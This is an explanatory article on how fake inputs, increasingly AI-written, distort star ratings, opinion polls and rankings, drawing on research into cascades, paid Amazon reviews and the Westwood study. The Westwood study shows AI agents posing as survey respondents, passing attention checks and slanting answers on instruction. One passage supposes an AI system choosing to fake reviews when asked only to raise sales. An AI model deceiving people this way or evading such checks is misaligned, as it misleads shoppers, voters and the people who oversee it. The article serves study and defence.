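# How AI can distort ratings, polls, trends and market odds to shift what people believe

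## How a public number can be moved, and how that moves beliefs

An aggregate signal is a public number or ranking computed from many people's inputs, such as a product's star average, an opinion poll result, a list of trending topics or the price in a prediction market. Prediction markets trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so people read the price as the event's probability. People use these numbers because they cannot test every kettle or interview every voter themselves. A shopper who sees that two thousand buyers gave a kettle an average of 4.6 stars can judge it in seconds instead of spending an afternoon on research.

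Someone who wants to change what a shopper believes can address her directly, with an advertisement or an argument, and she can then consider who is talking and why. He can also change a number she relies on, such as a product's rating. She never encounters him then, so nothing prompts the skepticism she might bring to a salesman.

People were manipulating public rankings before AI. In the mid-1990s, Business Week alleged that two management consultants, Michael Treacy and Fred Wiersema, had helped their own book onto the bestseller lists. According to Publishing Trends' *How Business Books Can Be Dirty Business* (2000), the pair spent at least $250,000 on a ring of buyers who bought 10,000 or more copies of *The Discipline of Market Leaders* from key retailers. They also channelled bulk orders for another 30,000 to 40,000 copies through bookstores. The money went on buying copies rather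 than telling readers that the book was good, but anyone who saw the list could draw that conclusion.

### From a fake input to a changed belief

The damage from such a manipulation depends on four quantities: displacement, reader weight, the number of readers and persistence. Displacement is how far the manipulation moves the signal from the value it would otherwise have had. Reader weight is how far a reader's belief moves towards the signal, as a share of the gap between the two. Persistence is how long the displacement lasts before later honest inputs or corrections undo it. If any of the four is near zero, so is the damage. For example, a false price changes no beliefs if nobody looks at it or everybody distrusts it.

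Suppose honest inputs have a mean of m, and fakes make up a share f of all inputs, each with the value x. The new average is (1 − f)m + fx, so the fakes move the average by f(x − m).

If a product has 1,000 honest ratings that average 3.8, adding 50 fake five-star ratings makes f about 0.048 (50 of 1,050) and raises the average by about 0.06, to 3.86. If a product with the same average has only 20 honest ratings, five fakes make up a fifth of the new total and raise the average by 0.24, to 4.04. Raising the first product's average by 0.24 would take 250 fakes.

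The formula also works for a poll if an answer for a candidate counts as 100 and any other answer as 0. When 5% of respondents are fake and all of them back a candidate whose true share is 50%, her share in the poll rises by 2.5 points. Market prices and trending ranks are not averages, so how far they move depends on other things, such as how much money is on the other side of a trade. But they too are easier to move when the numbers are small. In a thin market, one with few traders or little money, a small trade moves the price a long way.

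Because sites round averages, some fake ratings don't change the displayed number. If a site shows one decimal place, the product with 1,000 ratings goes from 3.8 to 3.9 once its average passes 3.85, which takes 44 fake five-star ratings. The next 98 don't change the displayed average. Nguyen (2026) notes in *Suspicious Perfection* that no finite number of five-star ratings can raise a lower average to exactly five, but a site will display a five once the average is high enough to round up to it.

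The effect of a manipulated number on a reader's belief is the displacement (how far the manipulation moved the number) times the reader weight (the fraction of the way she moves towards the number she sees). Suppose a reader thinks an event has a 50% chance, sees market odds of 60%, and moves 30% of the way towards them, to 53%. A weight of 30% is plausible, since people in laboratory tasks who revise a numerical guess after seeing somebody else's typically move less than half of the way. If the honest price would have been 55%, she would have moved to 51.5% anyway, so the manipulation accounts for 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 of the three percentage points she moved.

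The last two quantities should be considered together, because a wrong signal can mislead only the readers who see it while it is wrong. Honest inputs usually shorten that period. If the small product above gets 75 more honest ratings averaging 3.8, its five fakes go from a fifth of all ratings to a twentieth, and the average falls from 4.04 to 3.86. This assumes that the new raters judge for themselves. If they copy the ratings they see, the average can stay distorted even after the fakes are removed.

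### Why people follow the crowd, and when the crowd is wrong

Giving weight to an aggregate signal is usually sensible. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, starts from the same insight that if many people pooled their independent information, they would know the truth almost perfectly.

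Most of this benefit disappears without independence. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, gives a formula for the loss. If every pair among n inputs has correlation ρ, together they carry only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand inputs carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and a million carry hardly more. Correlated inputs are also more likely to be wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If the advisers err independently, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the hidden variable that determines who is right, that rises to about once in 2,000, and with 0.5 to about once in 67.

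A crowd can lose its independence even when nobody manipulates it and everyone acts sensibly. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) imagine people deciding in turn whether to adopt something that costs ½ and is worth either 1 or 0, with equal odds. Each person has a private hint that is right with probability p, and sees the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. The first person follows her hint. The second follows his if it agrees with her choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both adopt, the third person should adopt even if her own hint is bad, because two adoptions outweigh one hint. Her choice then reveals nothing about her hint, so the fourth person learns no more from the earlier choices than she did and should also adopt, as should everyone after him. This is an informational cascade,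 in which each person does best to ignore their own hint.

With p at 0.7, the paper's formula gives a 25% chance that the cascade settles on the wrong choice. One person relying only on her own hint would be wrong 30% of the time, so even an endless queue does barely better than its first member. If the people in the queue could see one another's hints, they would end up close to certain of the right choice.

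The 1992 model has no manipulators, but two planted adoptions at the start of the queue would set off the cascade whatever the thing was worth, as long as the third person believed they were honest. The same two adoptions among several hundred visible hints would have no effect. The timing of planted adoptions can therefore matter more than their number, at least when people choose by looking at what others chose.

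The model fits some real signals better than others. A download or an upvote is close to its all-or-nothing choice, but Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that people who can choose from a fine scale reveal more of what they know, and cascades may then never form. A buyer who has used a product for a month also has much better information than anyone in the model. Because a cascade rests on little information, a little new information can reverse it, so a prompt and credible disclosure may undo the effect of a few planted choices. The bandwagon effect, in which people move towards an option because it appears to be popular or winning, can also occur without a cascade, because some people like to conform.

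### Counting one source several times

People in a cascade reason correctly from what they can see. Correlation neglect is the error of treating repeated or coordinated inputs as independent evidence. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested how people reason when inputs overlap and the overlap is not hidden.

The participants, mostly students in Bonn, had to estimate an unknown number and earned more for accurate estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates directly. The other saw A's estimate and three messages from intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with that of B, C or D. Everyone knew how the information was produced and had passed a quiz on it. The second group could use A's estimate to work out the other three from the averages, so both groups had the same information.

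In one task the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each of the last three numbers was the average of computer A's 12 and another computer's number. Someone who took the four numbers at face value would answer 9.88, counting computer A several times. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In nine of the ten tasks, the two groups' answers differed significantly in the direction of double counting.

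Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale where 0 means full correction for the overlap and 1 means none. Their online appendix reports that the median score in the main experiment was 0.68 for the group with overlapping messages and 0.05 for the other group. Few people scored near the middle, because most either saw through the overlap or missed it almost entirely. Tripling the payments made participants think for longer but did not change the error.

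Two variations bear directly on manipulation. In the first, the error disappeared when there were only two computers and one intermediary. It rose again, by about 0.34 on the scale, when three intermediaries reported different mixtures of the same two estimates, although the arithmetic was no harder. More messages from the same sources were enough to mislead people. In the second variation, participants switched between overlapping and separate messages and were told to watch which kind they had. The error fell by 0.25, so people could do the arithmetic once they thought of it.

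A reader of online ratings is worse off than these participants in two ways. First, she usually cannot see that one person wrote fifty reviews, and when she cannot, believing them is not a reasoning error. Labels that expose a common source would help her only if someone could find the source first. Second, a manipulator chooses what the common source reports, so double counting it pushes her estimate in the direction he wants. Computer A was unbiased, so double counting it made participants' estimates swing too widely but did not push them up or down on average.

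A person who takes advice from an AI system can make the same mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a case where a person and an AI system draw on overlapping information, and the person treats their agreement as independent confirmation. A shopper who checks a star average against a chatbot that has read the same reviews is in roughly this position.

### Discounting a suspect signal

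Readers can fight back by giving the signal less weight. Mayzlin (2006), in *Promotional Chat on the Internet*, already raised the possibility that consumers who knew about disguised promotion would discount online recommendations. How much they should discount is a matter of probability, and Knapp (2026), in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, writes it down for a single review. The review gives a product's quality as m, on a scale from 0 to 1. A real reviewer reports truthfully, while a fake one does not know the quality and only wants a sale. An aware consumer's estimate is then

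Pr(fake | m) × average quality + (1 − Pr(fake | m)) × m.

Suppose average quality is 0.5, a review rates a product 0.9, and a quarter of such reviews are fake. A consumer who knows this should estimate the product's quality at 0.8. Her reader weight is the probability that the review is real, here 0.75. A naive consumer, who never considers that a review might be fake, has a weight of 1.

However, the reader also estimates 0.8 for a product that is really worth 0.9, so she protects herself from liars partly at the expense of honest sellers. The same happens with averages. Suppose half of the products showing 4.04 stars earned that rating, and the other half are 3.8-star products with a fifth of their ratings faked. If she can't tell them apart, her best estimate for each is 3.92, which is correct on average but too low for the honest products and too high for the others.

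Nguyen shows that this loss can be severe even when every buyer understands how sellers manipulate ratings. In his model, sellers can pay to raise their displayed score, and the platform gives a bonus to those at the top. As the bonus grows, more sellers pay for a higher score, until nearly all of them show five stars and buyers can no longer use the rating to tell them apart. A score of 4.9 may by then be a better sign, but hardly any seller displays it. Sceptical buyers can correct their view of what five stars means, but they cannot recover the distinctions that the sellers have erased. The result assumes that cheating has the same costs and profits for good and bad sellers with the same honest rating. Without some such assumption, manipulation need not destroy information. According to *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, another theoretical paper, it makes a forum more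 informative if better firms do more of it, and less informative if worse firms do.

Raising awareness of fake reviews also changes how people write reviews. In Knapp's model, as more consumers become aware, fake reviewers make more moderate claims to blend in. This helps consumers who are still naive, because the fakes mislead them less, but hurts those who were already aware, because fakes now appear among more of the reviews they used to trust. When honest reviewers also write strategically, they understate the quality of very good products to avoid looking fake. These results are theoretical, but an experiment with market prices, described below, has some bearing on how far real readers distrust a number.

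### What AI changes

AI mostly changes the supply of fake inputs. A manipulator who posted the same text fifty times was easy to detect, and producing fifty different texts used to require writers. A language model can now produce them at almost no cost, varying the tone and details of each. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that people could tell real product reviews from machine-written ones only 50.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Language models did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and particularly bad at judging fake negative ones, so their scepticism was misdirected. Coordinated inputs can therefore look independent to someone who reads them one at a time, and people give weight to an aggregate number because its inputs appear independent.

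Only inputs that a platform accepts can move its public number, and each may require an account, a verified purchase, a phone number or a place on a survey panel. Suppose a fake review costs $1 to write and $5 to post from an account that passes the checks. If AI makes the writing free, the total cost falls from $6 to $5. If posting is also free, the whole cost disappears. In a prediction market, moving the price takes money, not writing, and the manipulator can lose that money to anyone who trades against him. How much AI helps a manipulator therefore depends on what limited him before. AI may also make some accounts easier to obtain, which is a reason to ask in each case what a check verifies.

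Who decides to cheat also matters, because the remedies differ. People usually imagine a person who picks the target, has a model write the reviews and posts them through coordinated accounts, which pose as independent people but are under common direction. An AI system might also choose fake reviews on its own when somebody asks it only to raise sales. A further worry is the AI swarm, a group of many AI-run accounts that keep separate personas and adapt to one another in pursuit of one goal. A person might direct the swarm closely or hardly at all. The fakes move the rating by the same amount whoever is behind them. Fines and lawsuits can deter a person, but a system that chose the method itself calls for changes to its training, permissions or supervision. Investigators can't tell which of these happened just by finding machine-written text in fake reviews. They also need the instructions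 the system received and a record of what it did with them.

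## False votes and fake reviews in online ratings

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran a five-month experiment on a large news site to measure how a single false vote affects a comment's score. They published it in 2013 as *Social Influence Bias*. Users could vote comments up or down, and a comment's score was its upvotes minus its downvotes. The researchers randomly gave each of 101,281 comments a false upvote, a false downvote or no vote as soon as it appeared. Any later difference between the groups therefore came from that first vote, not from the quality of the comments.

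According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see a comment with no false vote. Comments with a false upvote also ended with scores 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to get a very high score. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that false downvotes had no similar lasting effect because some users followed them, others corrected them, and the two reactions cancelled out over time.

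Aral's explanation is that people are more sceptical of negative opinions than of positive ones. But the site's voting habits could produce much the same result. Users there tended to vote up anyway, and both kinds of false vote brought in more voters. If a false vote attracts ten extra voters and eight of them vote up, as they would on any comment, the score gains six points. That amplifies a false upvote and more than reverses a false downvote. The sociologist Duncan Watts raised a related doubt when the study came out, asking whether the positive bias was peculiar to this site. Extra turnout can't explain the whole effect, though. Taylor reports that the false votes also changed the proportion of upvotes within groups of users, and he found little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter, so at least some people voted differently because of the score they saw.

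The effect also varied by topic. False upvotes accumulated on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news. Nobody has a tested explanation for this.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, repeated the experiment on Reddit, where users submit posts and discuss them in comments, and did not find the same asymmetry. The experiment covered 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. They recorded each score four days later and subtracted their own vote.

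| Where the false vote went | Effect of an upvote on the final score | Effect of a downvote on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | No clear effect on the average | −37% |

How each site orders its comments may explain the difference. The news site did not sort comments by score, so a comment with a false downvote stayed visible and people could correct the vote. Reddit sorts by score and by default shows only the top 200 comments in a thread, so one early downvote can push a comment out of sight, where nobody corrects it. Glenski and Weninger suggest this as the probable reason, but they could not test it because they did not record each comment's position in its thread. The 37% is also a rough figure, because most posts ended with a score of 2 or less and the averages depend heavily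 on a few very popular items.

They also varied how long they waited to vote, up to an hour after an item appeared. The effect on comments faded as the delay grew, but on posts a vote an hour late worked nearly as well as an immediate one. Voting early therefore matters less in some rankings than the theory of cascades suggests.

### An inverted music chart

Matthew Salganik and Watts had already gone much further than a single vote in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), where they reversed an entire ranking. Their 12,207 participants visited a website where they could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site ranked the songs by downloads and showed the counts. Once early visitors had produced a true ranking, the researchers swapped the counts, so that the most popular song got the count of the least popular one, the second got the count of the second last,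 and so on. New visitors then added their downloads to the false counts.

For most songs the false popularity became real, as songs that the swap had promoted kept attracting downloads and songs that it had demoted kept missing them. Only the very best songs recovered in the long run. Besides moving success from some bands to others, the false ranking reduced the total number of downloads and weakened the link between how appealing a song was and how popular it became.

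This pattern makes sense if chart position mostly determines which songs people try, and they then download the ones they like. Suppose 100 people try a weak song at the top of the chart and 10% download it, while 20 people try a better song at the bottom. If 40% of those 20 download the better song, it gains eight downloads to the weak song's ten and falls further behind. If 60% do, it gains twelve and starts to catch up. A demoted song recovers only if it is good enough to make up for having fewer listeners, and few songs are that much better than their rivals. This would also explain the fall in total downloads, because visitors spent more of their listening time on songs they did not want.

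A site could weaken this kind of attack by ranking songs by downloads per listen instead of total downloads. A song's position on the list would then still affect how many people tried it, but would have much less effect on its score. A manipulator could still fake the ratio, but each honest listener who played the song without downloading it would lower it.

In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt is more optimistic about recovery. He argues that even if many people choose whatever is most popular, a substantial number who choose what is best can move the better option from a small minority into the lead, because each of their choices gives others a reason to do the same. This depends on people being able to tell what is best. Visitors to the music site could listen to a song before deciding whether to download it, but someone buying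 a humidifier online usually finds out how good it is only after paying. Even when the better option recovers, it does so too late for people who have already chosen, and a seller who only wants a few weeks of strong sales can still get them.

### Reviews that sellers buy

Many Amazon sellers have bought fake reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) examines private Facebook groups where sellers recruited people to review their products. On an average day in 2020, the researchers could find about 23 groups, with some 16,000 members each. A recruit bought the product and left a five-star review, and the seller refunded the price through PayPal. Sellers offered an extra payment, averaging $6.24, for only about 15% of products. Research assistants searched these groups from October 2019 to June 2020 and identified roughly 1,500 products, and the researchers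 then tracked the products' ratings and sales.

The total size of the market is less certain. In an article on the American Association for Physician Leadership's website, the same researchers estimated that as many as 4.5 million sellers had used the groups in a year, which looks too high. The groups they tracked averaged 568 requests a day each, or about 4.8 million a year in total. Nearly every request would have to come from a different seller to reach that estimate, but the researchers saw sellers post repeatedly.

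Most of the products were already established and well rated when recruiting began. Their average rating was 4.4 stars, and half of them had at least 45 reviews. Many, however, had falling sales. During the campaign, the average of each week's new ratings rose from 4.3 to about 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The overall average changed less because it still included older reviews. Sales rose from around 16 units a week to 20.

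Many sellers also cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so these increases alone don't prove that the reviews sold the products. But in mid-March 2020 Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. It appeared to target individual reviewers rather than particular products, so it was mostly bad luck for the sellers who were recruiting reviewers just then. They paid for reviews and got no significant increase in them. A working-paper version of the study compares 74 of these products with similar products whose sellers recruited reviewers at other times. It uses Amazon's sales rank, where a lower number means more sales. The number rose by about 22% for the 74 products, meaning their sales kept falling, and fell by about 16% for the others. This difference is good evidence that fake reviews increase sales, though 74 products is a small group.

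Ratings and sales began to fall within a week or two after recruitment ended, and average ratings ended up lower than before the campaign. The effect lasted longest in Amazon's search rankings, which shoppers are least likely to think of as ratings. The products' position there had improved along with sales, and it stayed better for at least two months.

The theoretical work described earlier leaves open whether manipulation helps or harms buyers, since that depends on whether better or worse sellers do more of it. On Amazon, later reviews indicate that it was mostly the worse ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70% after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. Among products that had been listed for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after recruitment stopped. Good new products that only needed their first few reviews would not have disappointed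 so many customers.

The costs also favour bad products, because a seller who gives away a product in exchange for a fake review loses less if it is cheap to make. The researchers estimate that a seller of a $25 product that costs $15 to make needs 2.4 extra genuine sales to pay for one fake review. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. Cost also explains why sellers on Amazon seldom attack competitors with fake one-star reviews, since each review would require buying the rival's product at full price.

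The value of an extra star is harder to estimate from these data, because a campaign changes the number of reviews and the search position as well as the average rating. The economist Michael Luca isolated the effect of the star rating in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), a study of restaurants in Seattle. The review site Yelp rounded averages to the nearest half star, so two restaurants with almost identical averages could display ratings half a star apart. By comparing restaurants on either side of the rounding points, Luca estimated that one extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%. The effect came from independent restaurants, while chains, which diners already know, had no measurable gain. This fits the earlier point that readers give a rating more weight when they have little other information.

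### Reviews written by AI

Nobody has a reliable count of how many reviews AI systems now write, because people who use them to deceive try to hide it. Most of the available estimates come from companies that sell detection tools. The Transparency Company, which makes software for finding fake reviews, reported in December 2024 on 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. It judged nearly 14% of them likely to be fake and 2.3 million, or about 3%, to be at least partly AI-written. Pangram Labs, which sells an AI text detector, reported in 2025 that about 3% of the reviews it checked on bestselling Amazon products were AI-written.

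The two figures agree, but both could be wrong. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human reviews, about two of those three percentage points are false alarms. A detector can also miss AI reviews, which would make its figure too low. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the problem. Even a perfect detector of AI text would not measure how many reviews are fake, because a genuine customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up her grammar, and the reviewers in the Facebook groups wrote their fakes themselves. A British government study in 2023 estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake, but it did not separate human writing from AI.

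Readers struggle to tell fake reviews from real ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, 288 British adults performed near chance when each judged 50 reviews, half of them genuine Amazon reviews and half written by OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. The researchers had studied a thousand real reviews and told the model to imitate their slang, varied length and spelling mistakes. Participants called 35.8% of the fake reviews fake, and 34.2% of the real ones. Their confidence averaged 67 out of 100, and the more confident people were no more accurate.

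Suppose one in ten reviews on a site is fake, and a shopper with these error rates discards every review she finds suspicious. She discards about a third of the honest reviews, and the share of fakes among the reviews she keeps falls from 10% to 9.8%.

Seven AI models did the same test and were right between 35.6% and 50% of the time. They made the opposite mistake, accepting nearly every review as genuine. Together they caught only about 9% of the fakes, and ChatGPT o1 recognised about 1% of the reviews it had written itself. The models date from early 2025 and have since been overtaken, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. They also judged one review at a time and had no special training. Earlier research found that a model trained to detect AI-written reviews did well where people struggled, but other studies found that such detectors can fail on text from a model that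 wasn't covered in their training. A platform that relies on the text alone must therefore keep retraining its detector as the models used to write reviews change.

AI would have saved sellers little money in the Facebook market, because most recruits received only a free product, and a language model doesn't reduce the cost of giving that product away.

### What limits the damage

The label "verified purchase" tells shoppers that the reviewer bought the product on the site. This makes fake reviews more expensive to post, but it doesn't guarantee that a review is honest. Among the products in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted carried the label, compared with 96% of those it left up. A shopper who trusted only verified reviews would have filtered out almost none of the fakes. The label is most useful against someone who wants to post thousands of reviews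 cheaply, which AI makes easy, and least useful against a seller who is willing to give away products in exchange for reviews.

A platform can see more than a shopper can, including what else a reviewer has reviewed. People recruited through the Facebook groups tend to review many unrelated products whose sellers buy reviews. A follow-up paper, *Detecting Fake-Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (2022), linked products that shared reviewers and found that products whose sellers bought fake reviews formed dense clusters. A program could find these clusters accurately even without training on known cheats. AI can rewrite a review in seconds, but that does not hide the shared reviewers if a seller has to recruit from the same pool of willing buyers as other sellers. A manipulator with a large supply of new accounts would be harder to catch this way.

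Coordinated false votes are much easier to detect than scattered ones because they concentrate activity. Glenski and Weninger used automated programs to cast about 129,000 false votes on Reddit, and their regular checks found no sign that the site was blocking or ignoring the votes. They were not promoting anything, so their votes fell on unrelated posts and comments. When a group tries to push one post up the page, spam filters can catch most such attempts.

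Detection also has to be quick. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products that had recruited reviewers, against 23% on comparable products. It removed longer reviews and those with photos more often, even though most people find these more trustworthy. But the median deletion came 53 days after the review appeared, while the median campaign lasted six days, so sellers had already made their extra sales. Sellers caught in the March 2020 purge, which removed reviews before they could affect sales, saw no benefit. Amazon also left products' improved search positions in place after deleting the reviews. The researchers propose removing both at the same time, which might make buying reviews unprofitable.

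A site can also keep early scores from influencing later ones by hiding them. Glenski and Weninger describe a comparison by Wu and Huberman of two websites, one that showed earlier ratings before a user voted and one that hid them until afterwards. Opinions followed regular patterns on the site that hid ratings, but ended up either neutral or strongly polarised on the site that showed them, with new votes reinforcing old ones. The two sites differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. Hiding scores also makes a site less useful, because people visit partly to find out what others liked. Glenski and Weninger also describe an experiment in which showing posts in random order produced the least biased ratings but put a lot of dull material in front of readers. A compromise is to hide a new item's score until the item has received a certain number of votes.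 This hides the score during the period when one false vote has the most influence, and readers lose little because a score based on three votes is hardly informative.

Legal penalties give sellers a reason not to fake reviews, but they don't correct the ratings themselves. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits six practices. These include creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including AI-generated reviews, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). If each review counted as a violation, a seller who bought fifty could in theory owe more than $2.6 million.

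In practice, someone has to identify the seller and bring a case. In October 2026, Newsroom America reported that a federal court had halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation, which offered help to victims of sexual blackmail. The FTC alleges that the company defrauded customers of millions with false promises and deceptive reviews. Reviews are only part of that case, so it is weak evidence that the agency will pursue an ordinary seller with a few dozen fakes. The FTC has also retreated from action against the makers of AI tools. In 2024 it barred the company Rytr from offering a service that generated detailed reviews from a few words of input, but it set that order aside in December 2025.

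British law puts more of the burden on platforms than the American rule, which generally exempts sites that merely host other people's reviews. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, bans fake reviews and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. The platform's duty matters most when the seller is abroad and hard to fine, because the platform is then the only party within regulators' reach. It is also the party that can see which accounts keep reviewing the same products.

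## AI respondents in online opinion polls

Readers of an opinion poll see only totals, whereas shoppers can read some of the reviews behind a star average. Poll readers therefore have to trust that the pollster questioned real people. Many pollsters find respondents through opt-in panels, which are pools of volunteers who take online surveys, usually for a small payment. Using a panel is cheaper and faster than drawing a random sample from the whole population, but anyone can volunteer, including someone who plans to have software answer the questions.

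A synthetic respondent is an AI agent that fills in a survey while posing as a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) reports the best-known test of one. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published the paper that November in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

For each survey, his program created a persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and party, using odds based on census figures. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then answered in character while keeping a memory of its earlier answers. Its instructions were general, about 500 words long, and gave no guidance on particular questions. The answers were consistent with each other. Reported rent rose with income, from an average of $591 a month in the lowest bracket to $2,154 in the highest. An 88-year-old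 persona had three children but spent no time at children's sports events, because hers had grown up. Personas with postgraduate degrees got 95.5% of state capitals right, compared with 30% for those who had not finished high school.

Pollsters use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, to catch simple bots and people who click without reading. Westwood gave 20 of these checks to an AI agent playing 300 personas, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. When he set tasks that are easy for a machine but that almost no human can do, the agent declined them 97.7% of the time.

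To save time, though, Westwood generated these answers without running the part of the program that operates a web page. The 99.8% figure therefore measures the quality of the answers and is little evidence of whether a survey site would have noticed odd typing or clicking. He also did not compare the agent with a large human sample, so he claims only that its answers are plausible enough to pass, not that they match what real people would say.

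One added instruction made the agent's answers partisan. On a question about the 2028 presidential election, 38.3% of the personas initially chose the Republican candidate. That share rose to 97.3% when Westwood told the agent to favour the Republicans and fell to 1% when he told it to favour the Democrats. The party affiliations the personas reported changed little, so the samples kept an ordinary mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Telling the agent never to answer negatively about China cut the share naming China as America's main military rival from 86.3% to 11.7%. The agent still answered in English when its instructions were in Russian, Mandarin or Korean.

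### How few fakes reverse a lead

Westwood warns of a small number of fake respondents among many real people, which would be harder to notice than a poll in which 97% of respondents back one candidate, a result nobody would believe.

If one candidate leads by a share m in a poll of n real people, she has m × n more supporters than her rival. Each fake respondent who backs the rival reduces that lead by one, so the rival moves ahead once there are more than m × n fakes. In a poll of 1,500 people, a 2-point lead is 0.02 × 1,500 = 30 people, so 31 fakes put the rival ahead. If the pollster stops at 1,500 responses, fakes take the place of real people and 30 are enough.

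Westwood calculated how many fake respondents it would have taken to flip seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead, equivalent to leads of about 0.6 to 3.3 points at the average sample size. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97.

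These numbers are small because the leads were small compared with the polls' ordinary error. When two candidates share nearly all the votes, the 95% margin of error on the lead is about 1.96/√n, or 5 points for a sample of 1,500. If the true lead is 2 points, a poll of that size with no fake respondents will show the wrong candidate ahead more than 20% of the time. Adding 31 fake respondents raises this to about 50%.

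In the example, the original leader's share falls by only about one point, but a 2-point lead becomes a deficit of less than a tenth of a point. Readers who look at the percentages see a close race either way, while those who look only at who is ahead get the opposite answer. A small shift can also change a rounded star rating.

Westwood's figure of 55 to 97 fake respondents depends on the choice of margin of error. It fits the margin for one candidate's share, which pollsters usually publish and which is about half the margin for the lead. Moving the new lead beyond the margin for leads would take roughly 90 to 140 fake respondents at the average sample size, which is still fewer than one respondent in ten.

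A small number of fake respondents can shift a polling average, even though combining many polls should make it harder to move. Westwood simulated ten polls of 1,500 people in which an attacker got fewer than 30 fake respondents into each of five polls, and a narrow lead in the average shrank to a statistical tie. Just under 30 fakes move the lead in one poll by about 1.9 points, so fakes in half of the polls move the average by about one point, although they make up 1% of all respondents.

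Averaging polls cancels random errors but not the shift from these fakes, because they all push the same way. Averaging ten polls cuts the sampling error on the lead from 5 points to about 1.6, so the one-point shift in the average is larger relative to the noise than the shift in any single poll. Comparing the five infiltrated polls with the five clean ones would not reveal much, since two groups of five honest polls can differ by 3 points by chance. An attacker who added the fakes partway through a campaign could also make the race appear to be moving.

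### Getting the fakes into the sample

Westwood calculated this attack but did not carry it out. Every fake needs an account on a survey panel, and the panel must select that account for the poll, so getting 31 fakes into a sample can take far more than 31 accounts. Suppose a panel of 100,000 members sends out invitations at random. If fakes and real members are equally likely to respond, the attacker needs about 2,000 accounts to make up 2% of a sample. If only a tenth of the real members respond and the fakes always do, the attacker needs about 200. However, the attacker could reuse the accounts in every later poll that drew on the panel.

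A survey that anyone with the link can answer doesn't have this protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one such survey, launched in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. A few dozen extra respondents in a large panel would not stand out the way this jump did.

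Random samples of addresses or phone numbers are much safer because the pollster decides whom to contact, so a manipulator can't volunteer. Westwood thinks they are probably immune. *Public opinion trends in American society* likewise describes the threat as much greater when an AI can opt into a sample than when researchers select a person who might use AI. Someone invited by post could still let a chatbot answer the survey, but that produces only one false response, and hundreds of strangers are unlikely to give their chatbots the same partisan instruction. Face-to-face interviews, which two long-running American surveys use, remove nearly all of the remaining risk.

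Critics of Westwood's paper mostly focus on how hard it is to get into a panel. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that completing a survey from a link is much easier than maintaining false identities on a panel that tracks devices, past behaviour and patterns across its members. Westwood tested only the easier task. He published the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that enter them into a survey site, so their complaint that he withheld his code is only partly true.

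PNAS rejected their reply in May 2026. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and another used to advise it. Prolific has an obvious interest in reassuring customers, but the objection about panels is still sound.

Most people who use AI to answer surveys probably want the payment and don't care who wins an election. Westwood estimates that his agent costs about five cents per survey, while a typical survey pays $1.50. Their AI responses can still bias a poll by accident. Without any partisan instruction, Westwood's AI personas preferred the Democrat by 56.3% to 38.3%, an 18-point lead. If they made up 5% of respondents in a poll that was otherwise tied, the Democrat would lead by 0.9 points. A different model might lean the other way.

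### How common AI respondents are

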